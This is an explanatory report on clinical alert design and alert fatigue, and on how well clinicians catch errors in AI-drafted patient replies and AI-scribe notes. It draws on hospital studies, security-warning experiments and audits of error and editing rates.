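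The trial ended early because the gate delayed treatment for four patients. According to Strom and Schinnar, one waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get the preventive antibiotic they should have had. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The researchers checked the records and found no infection or clotting event that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board judged the delays serious enough to stop the trial after about six months. The alert had involved only 52 patients in that group, so about one in 13 of them had their treatment delayed.

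Before the trial, the same board was so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether it was ethical to give the control group anything less.

On the main outcome, a clinician who did not reorder within ten minutes counted as a success, whether they had wisely dropped a dangerous order or given up on warfarin that the patient needed. Strom and Schinnar accept that they can't say whether the benefits outweighed the harms, since nobody had reviewed how the patients who did receive both drugs had fared. Giving both drugs is sometimes right. In the press release, Strom gave HIV as an example and estimated that some 300 patients a year at the university's hospitals received both.

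Strom, quoted in HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good*, concluded that such alerts "should be used extremely judiciously", when there is no alternative. His example was prescribing isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

### Hard and soft stops on duplicate blood tests

Blocking an order does less harm when it is for a blood test the patient has already had that day. The pathologist Gary Procop and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic, a large Ohio hospital group, first tried pop-ups that warned doctors about duplicate tests. "Only rarely did physicians read the alert," Procop told Physician's Weekly, adding that many clicked through it to get to their next task.

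In 2011 the clinic replaced the warning with a hard stop. A committee listed more than 1,200 tests that nobody should need twice in a day, and a doctor who wanted a repeat had to phone the laboratory and justify it. Procop (2014) reports that the gate blocked 11,790 duplicate orders in two years and saved $183,586, or about $16 an order. The researchers looked for harm to patients and found no reports of any.

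Procop's team also compared the hard stop with a soft stop that let the doctor order the duplicate without giving a reason. The hard stop prevented 92.3% of the duplicates and the soft stop 42.6%. No other study compares the two kinds of gate so directly, but the researchers did not randomise anyone. Maguire explains in *Shutting down orders for duplicate tests* that the hard stop ran at the clinic's main campus and the soft stop at its regional hospitals.

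Half the practitioners at those regional hospitals were private doctors, and many of them might still write an order on paper and hand it to a clerk. Procop told Maguire that he didn't want a clerk or nurse "stuck in the middle between the doctor and the hard stop". Passing orders through a clerk could also have weakened the soft stop, because the person who saw the alert may not have been the one who wanted the test. Some of the gap between 92.3% and 42.6% may therefore come from differences between the hospitals.

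The clinic had also set up the hard stop so that it would rarely be wrong. It introduced the hard stop in stages and left out any disputed test. A technologist who worked closely on the project could remove a test from the list at short notice. The few complications were minor. The Pennsylvania alert, by contrast, covered a combination that some patients needed urgently.

Horng, Joseph and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* that doctors phoned to override only 3% of the Cleveland alerts, and that the clinic's savings figure did not include the time doctors spent on those calls. The low override rate could mean that nearly all the duplicates were unnecessary, or that some doctors wanted the test but not enough to call.

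Horng and colleagues got a similar result to Cleveland's soft stop without using a gate. In a Boston emergency department, their software put a red highlight around the checkbox of any order that someone had already placed during the visit, and doctors did not have to dismiss it. After the highlight was introduced, unintentional duplicates fell by 49% for laboratory tests and by 40% for scans and x-rays. Duplicate drug orders, which were already rare, did not change significantly.

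The study compared the year before with the year after, so something else could have contributed. It also counted a duplicate only if someone later cancelled one of the two orders, so it would have missed duplicates that nobody noticed. Still, Horng and colleagues plausibly attribute the success to the highlight's timing. Doctors saw it while they were choosing the test, whereas a pop-up usually appears after they have decided.

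### A review of 69 alert studies

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a systematic review of 69 studies of prescribing alerts of all kinds, found that 58 (84.1%) reported better prescribing. The less rigorous studies reported a benefit more often, with 50 of the 56 before-and-after and time-series studies doing so, compared with eight of the 13 randomised trials. Forty of those 56 did not account for seasonal changes, and only two of the 13 trials clearly concealed the group assignments from the people enrolling participants. For drug interactions, the subject of both Pennsylvania trials, alerts improved prescribing in only five of the ten studies in which the reviewers could isolate the effect.

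The reviewers conclude that interruptive alerts are the only kind supported by randomised trials. None of the 13 trials they counted tested a passive alert, although all four weaker studies of passive alerts found a benefit. Their tables do not appear to include the Pennsylvania trial of the forced response, in which the passive alert did just as well as the interruptive one. They also found that many studies describe their alerts too briefly to show which design features helped, so an 84.1% success rate for alerts is little evidence of whether stricter alerts work better than looser ones.

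Evidence about patients' health is scarcer. Seven of the 11 studies that measured it reported a benefit, including fewer falls and shorter hospital stays. One found more surgical infections after an alert was introduced to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery, though its researchers considered the rate acceptable.

### What a gate can verify

Hard stops changed behaviour in Philadelphia and Cleveland when milder prompts did little, which is the argument for putting one on AI drafts. But those gates enforced rules that a programmer could write down. The Cleveland software only had to check for an existing laboratory order for the same test that day. ACP's *Computerized clinical decision support may help reduce unnecessary C. diff testing* (2022) describes a similar rule at 15 American hospitals, where testing for a gut infection fell after the software began stopping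 orders for patients who had recently taken laxatives or had already had the test. Both facts are in the patient's record, and the software can also detect whether the doctor went ahead with the order.

These gates can work even if nobody reads them. A Cleveland doctor who closes the message unread still can't order the second blood test without a phone call. The 92.3% measures how well the software blocked duplicates, so it isn't evidence that hard stops make people pay attention.

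No one has a rule that software could use to tell careful reading from careless reading, because the difference lies in what the reader compares with the draft and whether they would have noticed a mistake. Software can record time on screen and scrolling, so a gate could require a doctor to keep the draft open for 40 seconds and scroll to the end, but the doctor could do both while thinking about the next patient. A colleague who knew the case well might read the same draft properly in 15 seconds and then have to wait.

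If a gate requires an edit and 19 drafts in 20 contain no serious error, a careful reader would often have to change a good sentence just to send the message. The log would then fill with edits that had nothing to do with checking.

Software can verify only that someone responded. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* reports that clinicians responded to all 11,350 high-priority alerts, because the system required them to act on every one. A mandatory checkbox on AI drafts would also produce a 100% response rate.

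A hard stop in the strict sense requires a third party, so a second clinician would have to release each draft. The computer could confirm that the second clinician clicked, but not that either clinician had read the draft. The Pennsylvania pharmacists had a specific danger to discuss when a clinician phoned, but a colleague releasing a stream of ordinary drafts would have nothing similar to discuss. Each clinician might also assume that the other had done the checking.

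The delays would also fall mostly on good drafts. At the illustrative error rate of 5%, a hard stop on 1,000 drafts would hold up 950 good ones to catch at most 50 bad ones. Many patient messages can wait a few hours, but a reply telling someone to go to hospital can't. The Pennsylvania board stopped its trial because of delays caused by a gate that appeared only for a combination known to be dangerous.

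Hard stops could still be useful for checking particular facts in a draft. Software could refuse to send a message recommending a drug on the patient's allergy list, or to file a discharge summary with an empty dose field. The software would then be doing the checking, and it would catch only errors that someone had foreseen. The San Diego draft that suggested an elbow x-ray would have passed any such rule, because the suggestion was reasonable in general and the doctor used knowledge of how elbows get injured to reject it.

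The written justification may be a better model, since the doctor has to write something about the specific case. A gate on drafts could require the doctor to write down what they had compared the draft with. That would be a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think for themselves before or while they use AI output. Experimenters have tested several of these outside clinical alerts.

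But the antibiotic prompt was designed to reduce prescriptions, and clinicians could avoid writing an explanation by not prescribing. The Cleveland hard stop worked the same way, because the easiest response to the alert was to drop the duplicate test. A gate on AI drafts would lack this advantage, because the easiest way past it is to paste in the explanation that worked last time or tick the checkbox without reading the draft.

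## Why do people stop reading a prompt they have seen many times?

A mandatory checkbox would appear with every AI draft, so how people treat the hundredth prompt matters more than how they treat the first. Researchers have three main explanations for why people stop reading, based on research into clinical alerts and computer warnings, not AI drafts. In all three, people end up clicking through quickly, but the explanations call for different remedies.

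Habituation comes from repetition alone. The brain builds a model of what a prompt looks like and spends less effort on each new prompt that matches it. A break from the prompt or a new design should therefore bring some attention back.

Learned irrelevance is the partly rational side of alert fatigue, in which people ignore prompts because few have been worth reading. Removing the useless prompts should help, but redesigning them shouldn't help for long, because people will soon discover that the new versions are no more useful.

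Overload is a shortage of time or concentration. An overloaded person skips prompts they would read on a quieter day, regardless of how familiar the prompts are, so the remedy is fewer prompts or more time.

### Reminders at New York health centres

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested explanations of this kind in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, for things like overdue vaccines and diabetes tests, and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

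Clinicians who got more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. The likelihood of accepting any one reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit. Clinicians above the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8% of them, while those below it accepted 26.7%.

A higher share of repeated reminders was also associated with lower acceptance, which fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise. For the median clinician, about a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning they had already appeared to that clinician for the same patient in the same year.

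Clinicians' overall workload made no visible difference to the share of reminders they accepted. Those with more visits a year than the median accepted 21.8%, and those with fewer accepted 20.6%. But visits per year is a crude measure that may reflect whether clinicians work full-time more than how rushed they are. The records didn't cover time pressure or interruptions, so a lack of time to read could still matter.

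Ancker and colleagues attribute their results to overload, which for them includes the effort of sorting useful alerts from useless ones. The results fit learned irrelevance at least as well, because the researchers used repeated reminders as a proxy for uninformative ones. Some repeat overrides may also reflect an earlier decision rather than inattention. A doctor who decided in January that a patient didn't need a test may have no reason to reconsider in March. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 87.9% of its later appearances for that patient, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it.

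Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders month by month to see whether repetition itself made acceptance decline, an effect they call desensitisation. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, and patients who came late in the season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. For two others, acceptance rose slowly for six months before declining, and the rest had no clear pattern.

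This is weak evidence against habituation, because the median clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so a new one in the same format would have looked familiar on its first day. Ancker and colleagues accept that such heavy exposure may have hidden an effect. They also cite a study by Embi and Leonard (2012) in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

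A steady response rate can also hide poor compliance. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, Chen, Cutrona and colleagues (2023) tracked a reminder to ask cancer patients about smoking and found that completion stayed stable for a year. Staff clicked to confirm that they had documented the screening in 55% of 5,121 visits, but the researchers found the results on record in only 32%. So in at least 1,170 visits, staff had confirmed documentation that the researchers could not find. Some of that gap may be a tracking problem, since Chen and colleagues say that completion needs to be tracked more accurately.

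### Why frequent overriders see more alerts

Cho, Slight and colleagues studied alerts about drugs and doses unsuitable for patients with weak kidneys in the 36 Harvard-affiliated practices described earlier (*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, 2014). Over three years, 40 prescribers triggered more than 20 alerts each and overrode 90.5% of them. The other 544 prescribers overrode an average of 70%.

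The comparison of the 40 prescribers is a snapshot and doesn't adjust for differences between their patients or drugs, so it can't show that seeing more alerts made them less responsive. Those with the most alerts may have had more patients who had taken the drug for years without trouble.

Overriding can also cause more alerts. A doctor who heeds the warning and switches the patient to another drug won't see it again for that prescription, while a doctor who overrides it may see it at every renewal. About four in five of the overrides that Cho and colleagues analysed by prescription type were renewals. The higher override rate could therefore explain the larger number of alerts.

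The volume of kidney alerts was also modest. The 40 prescribers triggered almost half of the 4,120 alerts, or roughly 50 each over three years. That is fewer than two a month, though they also received other kinds of alert.

Cho and colleagues checked the charts for signs of careless overriding. Among prescribers with more than 20 alerts, they judged 28.4% of overrides by the 25 most frequent overriders to be appropriate, compared with 31.6% of those by the others. If fatigue had made the frequent overriders careless, the gap would probably be larger, although the comparison group contained only ten people.

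### Does removing useless alerts help?

If people ignore alerts because most are useless, they should respond better once the useless ones are removed. Ancker and colleagues cite a study by Simpao and colleagues in which pharmacists' override rate at a children's hospital fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts.

The override rate could have dropped only because the hospital removed alerts that pharmacists always overrode. Suppose they override 93 of 100 alerts, and the hospital removes 50 of those 93. They would then override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without reading any alert more carefully than before. A fairer test would compare how pharmacists responded to the alerts that were kept, before and after the change.

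Hospital monitors also provide evidence for learned irrelevance. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies that examined alerts from devices worn by patients. The effects were mainly negative in 30 of them, and several linked frequent false alarms to slower or weaker responses. In some hospitals, staff deliberately switched alarms off.

People who have learned to ignore a prompt may not feel tired of it. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that staff didn't rely on their system's ineffective alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved there". So asking users whether a checkbox annoys them would be a poor way to find out whether they still read it.

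### Security warnings in a brain scanner and on phones

Experiments on computer warnings can isolate the effect of repetition better than hospital records, because the researchers decide what each person sees. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used functional MRI to track brain activity. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further with more viewings. If attention fades that quickly, monthly acceptance rates would miss most of the decline.

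Some of the same researchers followed the effect over five consecutive days in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018). They scanned 15 people's brains while tracking their eyes. Participants saw 260 images a day, including 20 security warnings that appeared four times each without changing and another 20 that appeared in four different designs. Their eyes settled on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered overnight, but not enough to cancel the decline.

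People don't normally see 160 security warnings in half an hour, so the researchers also ran a field experiment with 102 students on their own Android phones. Every weekday for three weeks, each student downloaded and ranked three apps from an online store, without knowing that the researchers had built it. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app wanted. The researchers had told the students never to install an app that asked for any of four risky permissions, such as permission to sell their browsing data, and had tested them on the list. More than a third of the warnings listed one of these four permissions.

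Students whose warnings always had the same design rejected 87% of risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. They knew the rule, could lose course credit for breaking it too often, and saw fewer than five warnings a day on average.

### What a changing design gained

The other students in the field experiment saw warnings that changed their look each time, using 16 variations, half of them animated. In this group, rejection of risky apps fell from 87% to 76% over three weeks and ended 21 percentage points higher than with the fixed design.

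This comparison helps separate habituation from learned irrelevance. Installing a risky app harmed no one in the experiment, so students may have learned that the warnings didn't matter. Vance and colleagues accept that this may have contributed to the decline. But the lack of harm was the same in both groups, so it can't easily explain why students did so much worse with the fixed design. Habituation is the more likely cause of that gap, while either could explain the 11-point fall among students who saw changing designs.

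The gain lasted all three weeks, but the students were slowly getting used to the changing warnings too. The researchers followed them only for those three weeks, while a hospital might use the same checkbox for years. Returning to an old design also seems to undo the benefit. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier work by Kim and Wogalter in which a new warning design made people more alert, but their habituation returned when the old design did.

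### Making people touch the text

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested pop-up designs that delayed people or required an action. One made users sweep the mouse across the important text before they could continue, and another made them retype it. In one experiment, participants answered the same pop-up many times while one of its text fields contained nothing useful, and then the field changed to show information they needed. People who saw designs that slowed them down were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those who saw a plain pop-up.

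Everyone in that experiment had seen many repetitions, so it couldn't measure the effect of repetition. A follow-up study, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), added groups that saw fewer. With more repetition, the share of people who responded to the change in the plain pop-up fell to about a third, but repetition made no difference with two designs that forced people to interact with the changing text.

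Habituation explains only part of the threefold drop. The text field had been useless throughout the repetitions, so participants had also learned, correctly, that they could ignore it. The result is still relevant to review gates, because people learn the same thing from a prompt that is nearly always unnecessary.

### Habituation to a prompt nobody has seen before

People can be used to a prompt before they first see it. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues asked 600 online participants to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a routine notice reported their score, and they had to click "continue". Some participants, chosen at random, saw a security warning in place of the notice after their first picture. Others saw it after their fifteenth, having dismissed 14 routine notices.

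After the 14 notices, the click-through rate for a location-permission warning that closely resembled the routine notice rose from about 25% to about 46%, or 2.6 times the odds. The odds nearly doubled for a somewhat similar warning about a browser extension, but that result was only just significant on a one-sided test.

Two warnings that looked quite different showed no significant change. Few people clicked through either to begin with, so the design may not fully explain this.

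Tiredness does not seem to explain the pattern, because people responded to an unexpected picture of a yellow duck no faster after 14 notices than at the start. The researchers concede that participants may have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click.

A much larger field experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog in 12 versions, which varied features such as the politeness of the request and the button wording. The more a dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more users blindly accepted it. Polite requests and buttons that stressed a free choice made people less likely to consent. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that years of compulsory licence agreements had trained people to accept anything that looked like one. They inferred this from the pattern of clicks,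 because the experiment did not control which agreements people had seen before.

Spillover of this kind might help explain why clinicians at Duke University closed most inpatient alerts so quickly despite seeing few of them. They would also have been clicking through many other boxes at work and at home.

### The same conditions in an AI review checkbox

A checkbox on every AI draft is likely to cause habituation, because its wording and position stay the same while the draft changes. A box beside "I have reviewed this reply" also looks much like one beside "I have read the terms and conditions", so some users will probably tick it by reflex on the first day.

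Reviewers may also learn to ignore the prompt because it rarely coincides with an error, an effect called learned irrelevance. More than a third of the app warnings concerned a real breach of the students' instructions, whereas at the illustrative error rate of 5%, only one review prompt in 20 would accompany a draft with an error. A reviewer who ticks the box without reading will usually face no consequences, and may never hear about the errors they missed.

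Overload depends on the setting, but the checkbox comes at a bad time almost everywhere. It appears when the user has finished with one message and wants to send it and move on. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue* described opening a chart with "a very specific goal" and having no interest in an alert about something else. A reminder to review a draft does relate to the user's current task, but ticking the box is much quicker than checking the draft.

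Changing the look of the checkbox would probably help less than it did for security warnings. The app warnings contained the risky permission, so a student who looked at one had a good chance of seeing the danger. A red or wobbling checkbox draws the eye to the checkbox, not to the mistake in the draft.

Making people interact with the draft itself is more promising, at least for short and predictable details. Software could require a doctor to retype the dose before sending a message, and this might remain effective with repetition. But a doctor can copy a wrong dose without comparing it with the chart.

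## Do clinicians catch the errors in AI-drafted messages and notes?

Research on alerts and warnings applies to AI drafts only by analogy, but several groups have now studied the drafts directly, by planting errors in replies to patients or by tracking how much of each clinic note doctors change. Nearly all of this work measures how well people review drafts, without comparing different review requirements. It can therefore show how many errors reviewers miss, but not whether a mandatory checkbox would help them catch more.

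### Twenty doctors and four wrong replies

The most direct test is a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four drafts contained deliberately planted errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed them.

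Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors:

- A typo in the name of a medication.
- Outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines.
- A reply that failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- A reply that put a child's symptoms down to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. On average, a physician missed two-thirds of the bad drafts, and only one corrected all four.

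Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each bad draft unedited. For each draft, at least four others edited the reply but did not fix the error, and they would have appeared as reviewers in an edit log.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use. Yet 19 of the 20 had sent at least one uncorrected error, including at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe.

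Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' vigilance may have dropped because most of the drafts were fine. If so, doctors could do worse in practice if errors are rarer there than in the exercise, where more than one in five drafts were wrong. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of the AI drafts risked severe harm or death. At that rate, doctors would see a dangerous draft about once in 14 replies, whereas the simulation included a wrong draft once in every four or five.

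Other features of the simulation may have led the physicians to miss more errors than they would in practice. The patients were fictitious, so a careless reply could not hurt anyone, and the physicians had no history with the patients to draw on. The sample was also small, and when 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 43% to 82%.

The study did not compare physicians who had to tick a box or sign a statement with physicians who didn't. Its results show how the reviewers performed and how much room there is for improvement, but not whether such a requirement has any effect.

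### Errors that doctors notice and leave in

A doctor who sends a wrong draft unedited may still have read it. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine eye surgeons at an Indian hospital to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. The group answered every question three times, once with each method in the table. Other surgeons in the study then rated the answers without knowing which method had produced them.

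| Method | Drafts edited | Average time per answer | Average time when edited | Answers rated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write from scratch | – | 52.0 seconds | – | 14 |
| Edit the AI draft directly | 34 of 144 | 27.9 seconds | 50.2 seconds | 7 |
| Tell the AI what to change | 51 of 144 | 46.4 seconds | 85.3 seconds | 5 |

Surgeons who could edit the drafts directly left more than three-quarters of them unchanged. One draft told patients to wait a week after surgery before washing their hair. A surgeon who would normally advise two weeks noticed the difference but approved the draft because it was "not completely wrong". Requiring that surgeon to tick a box marked "I have reviewed this reply" would have changed nothing, because the surgeon had already reviewed it.

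The surgeons corrected some obvious errors. One draft said that no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery, and a surgeon rewrote it to explain that some steps use needles.

Leaving a draft unedited was often reasonable. The raters judged answers based on drafts to be more accurate and complete than the ones the surgeons wrote themselves, which averaged only 90 characters. The surgeons also seem to have had time to read what they approved, since drafts were roughly 60 words long and the study's averages imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each one they left unedited. But these were general questions that an experienced surgeon can answer from memory, whereas a reply about a particular patient's medication may require checking the chart.

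In live use, doctors can also reject a draft by ignoring it. In one pilot described by Hu and colleagues, clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts, and only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in real-world pilots, and clinicians nearly always needed to edit drafts before sending them. Physicians in Biro's study had to deal with every draft, including ones they might have ignored in practice. Poor review can do only limited damage while doctors ignore most drafts. If doctors use more drafts because the quality improves, patients will depend more on how well doctors check them.

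### Careful editing can use up the time saved

Clinics adopt drafting tools partly to save time, and checking a draft takes time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* covers 75 staff at a New York health system, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The drafts cut message turnaround time by 6.76%. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds.

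The 20-second saving already accounts for whatever checking the staff did. If they had also spent half a minute opening the chart to confirm a dose, the draft would have slowed them down. Staff chose which drafts to use, presumably those that needed the least work, so a typical draft might save even less.

The New York researchers estimate that reviewing a draft adds 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message alone, so a message that takes 20 seconds to read would take 47 seconds with its draft. Tai-Seale and colleagues also found longer reading times in San Diego, and no reduction in the time spent replying.

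In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth College (2026) compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. They estimated the editing burden by counting what a clinician would have to add or delete to turn the draft into the reply. The best drafts would have reduced the editing by only 25% to 26%.

This is partly because clinicians differ so much. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it would have saved just 24%. A doctor may therefore rewrite most of a safe draft to suit their own judgement and style, which takes time without removing any errors.

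According to Dartmouth's account of the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would spend writing the responses themselves. The researchers didn't time anyone, but they plan to study actual editing time later. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts will help substantially only when the doctor edits less than 30% of the content.

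Sharma and colleagues found that surgeons took an average of 50.2 seconds when they edited a draft directly and 52.0 seconds when they wrote an answer from scratch. The overall average was lower, at 27.9 seconds, because the surgeons left most drafts unedited. The edited drafts may have dealt with harder questions, but almost all the time saved in this study came from drafts that the surgeons approved unchanged.

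Doctors who use AI drafts to get through their inbox faster have a strong reason to approve them without much checking, and a mandatory checkbox doesn't remove that reason.

### How many AI-written notes contain errors?

Reviewing a clinic note differs from reviewing a message because the doctor took part in the conversation and can compare the draft with their memory of it. The evidence on notes is less direct, because researchers have counted both errors in drafts and edits to them, but usually not in the same notes.

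*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at UC Davis Health in California, in which 31 physicians created 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. For 356 of their own draft notes, the physicians rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. They found an error that risked serious harm in 19 of these drafts (5.3%). One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which wasn't the plan. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

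The scribe's vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. We can't tell whether any of those 143 notes contained a serious error, because the error ratings come from a different sample. If serious errors were as common in them as in the rated drafts, about eight would have had one. But physicians may have left these notes alone because they were correct.

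One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words, while another using the same scribe changed 69.3%. Differences in accuracy are unlikely to explain a gap this wide, so specialty or taste probably accounted for much of the editing.

The 5.3% figure includes only errors that the physicians noticed. They were probably looking harder than usual, because the rating form asked about four specific kinds of problem. But few of them kept up the ratings. The organisers asked each physician to rate 20 notes, about 620 in all. They received 356 ratings, even though they sent regular reminders, the physicians had volunteered for the pilot, and the form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in.

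An outside check, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), found errors in many more notes. It examined 565 notes that three commercial AI scribes wrote from the same 142 consultations, which included recordings with actors as patients and scenarios written by the researchers. AI models proposed errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each one. In 31.3% of the notes, the panel failed to refute at least one error. Clinicians who checked samples of these remaining errors agreed that nearly all were real.

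Many of the errors concerned allergies and medication. Two of the scribes also described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. During one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not, and the scribe still wrote an examination section describing the rash. A reviewer could catch that mistake without a recording, just by remembering that the consultation was a call.

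The 31.3% figure warrants some caution. It falls to 24.8% when invented identities and dates are excluded, since a patient record would normally have supplied them. The share of sampled notes containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strict a standard the reviewers applied. The lead author is at Composo, a company that runs automated checks on AI output. No doctor had reviewed or corrected the notes, so the study measures errors before review and doesn't show how many a reviewer would miss.

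Doctors' complaints give a much lower count. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed feedback on an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco. Physicians left written comments on only 467 of 50,123 patient visits, or 0.93%. Of the safety-related comments, the largest group concerned medication errors, such as wrong doses and misspelt drug names.

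Those comments came from 55 physicians, one of whom sent 151. The other 415 sent none. As Dai and colleagues point out, doctors may correct an error without reporting it, so the lack of a comment doesn't show either that a note was right or that the doctor missed an error.

None of these studies gives a detection rate for errors in notes. The UC Davis and San Francisco figures include only errors that doctors noticed, and the notes in the three-scribe study were never given to doctors to correct.

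Doctors who reject an AI draft and write the note themselves can also make mistakes. Fox and colleagues cite a comparison by an AI scribe vendor that reported invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physician-written notes for the same visits. The vendor had an interest in the result, and the method was crude.

### A compulsory review period in Sweden

The closest thing to a study of required review for AI notes is *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated Across Care* (Sanmark, 2026), from Capio, a large healthcare provider in Sweden. It reports that clinicians there can't transfer an AI note to the medical record without a mandatory review period. The scribe, made by Tandem Health, also restricts the entry of large blocks of unreviewed text, and site managers can monitor how often clinicians edit and transfer notes.

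In the terms used here, the review period is a forced delay and a soft stop.

Between April 2024 and October 2025, clinicians generated 376,596 notes with the scribe. For 138,196 of them, or about 37%, the system recorded no edits. (The paper also gives a figure of about 42%, which doesn't match these counts.)

More than a third of notes had no recorded editing time, but the data can't show whether clinicians read them or just waited out the delay before filing. The system measured editing from the first change to the last, so a clinician who spent two minutes reading a correct note and changed nothing would have recorded no editing time.

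The researchers also don't know what happened to the unedited notes. Follow-up conversations with users suggested that some clinicians transferred them to the medical record unchanged, some corrected them there after the transfer, and others abandoned them and wrote their own. The scribe tracks transfers, but the researchers did not have this information for individual notes.

The study also had no comparison group using the scribe without the review period. Without that period, the share of unedited notes might have been higher or the same. The study shows only that many drafts can go unedited in the tool even with a forced delay.

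Its data on changes over time are more informative, and they show little change in editing. Among notes that clinicians edited, the median editing time was 84.0 seconds during a user's first two months and 84.5 seconds afterwards. The share of notes left unedited was 42.4% early on and 41.2% later. If clinicians had stopped correcting drafts as they got used to the scribe, editing time should have fallen or the share of unedited notes should have risen.

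Steady editing doesn't rule out habituation. In the experiments on security warnings, attention fell within days, so comparing the first two months with everything after could miss an early drop. Capio's clinicians had also received about five hours of training before the measurements began. Clinicians could also keep editing as much while checking the facts less carefully.

Clinicians at Capio had the same incentive to keep reviews short as those answering messages. In a survey, 177 established users estimated that the scribe had cut their documentation time from 6.7 minutes per note to 4.7. Capio's clinicians spent about a minute and a half on each draft, while those in the simulations cited by *For the record* spent a mean of 4.5 minutes. Taking that long at Capio would have added three minutes per note, more than the estimated two-minute saving. The comparison is rough, because it combines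 a median with a mean and the simulated notes may have needed more work.

Some of the paper's authors have a stake in the product. Two work for Tandem Health, a third is its chief executive, and the lead author is married to one of the two employees. The researcher who did the statistical analysis had no ties to the company.

### Noticing what a draft leaves out

AI scribes leave things out as well as making things up. At UC Davis, physicians found accidental omissions in 18% of the rated drafts and invented information in 11.5%. Fox and colleagues cite other audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors, but they found only 23.1% using their own strict method.

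An invented statement may be more dangerous than an omission. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinicians reviewed nearly 13,000 sentences and found an omission rate of 3.45% and an invention rate of 1.47%. *For the record* gives the same rates and adds that 44% of the invented sentences could have caused major harm, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. These figures imply about six major errors of each kind per 1,000 sentences, but the two totals are only roughly comparable because the evaluation counted omissions per sentence of the conversation and inventions per sentence of the note.

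Omissions should be harder to catch because there is nothing on the page to question. One UC Davis draft left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed, and a reader could have caught the omission only by remembering the scan.

To be sure that nothing is missing, a doctor would have to list the important facts from the visit and look for each one in the note. The lists that Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compiled for their test consultations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* averaged roughly 25 to 33 core facts, depending on the source of the consultation.

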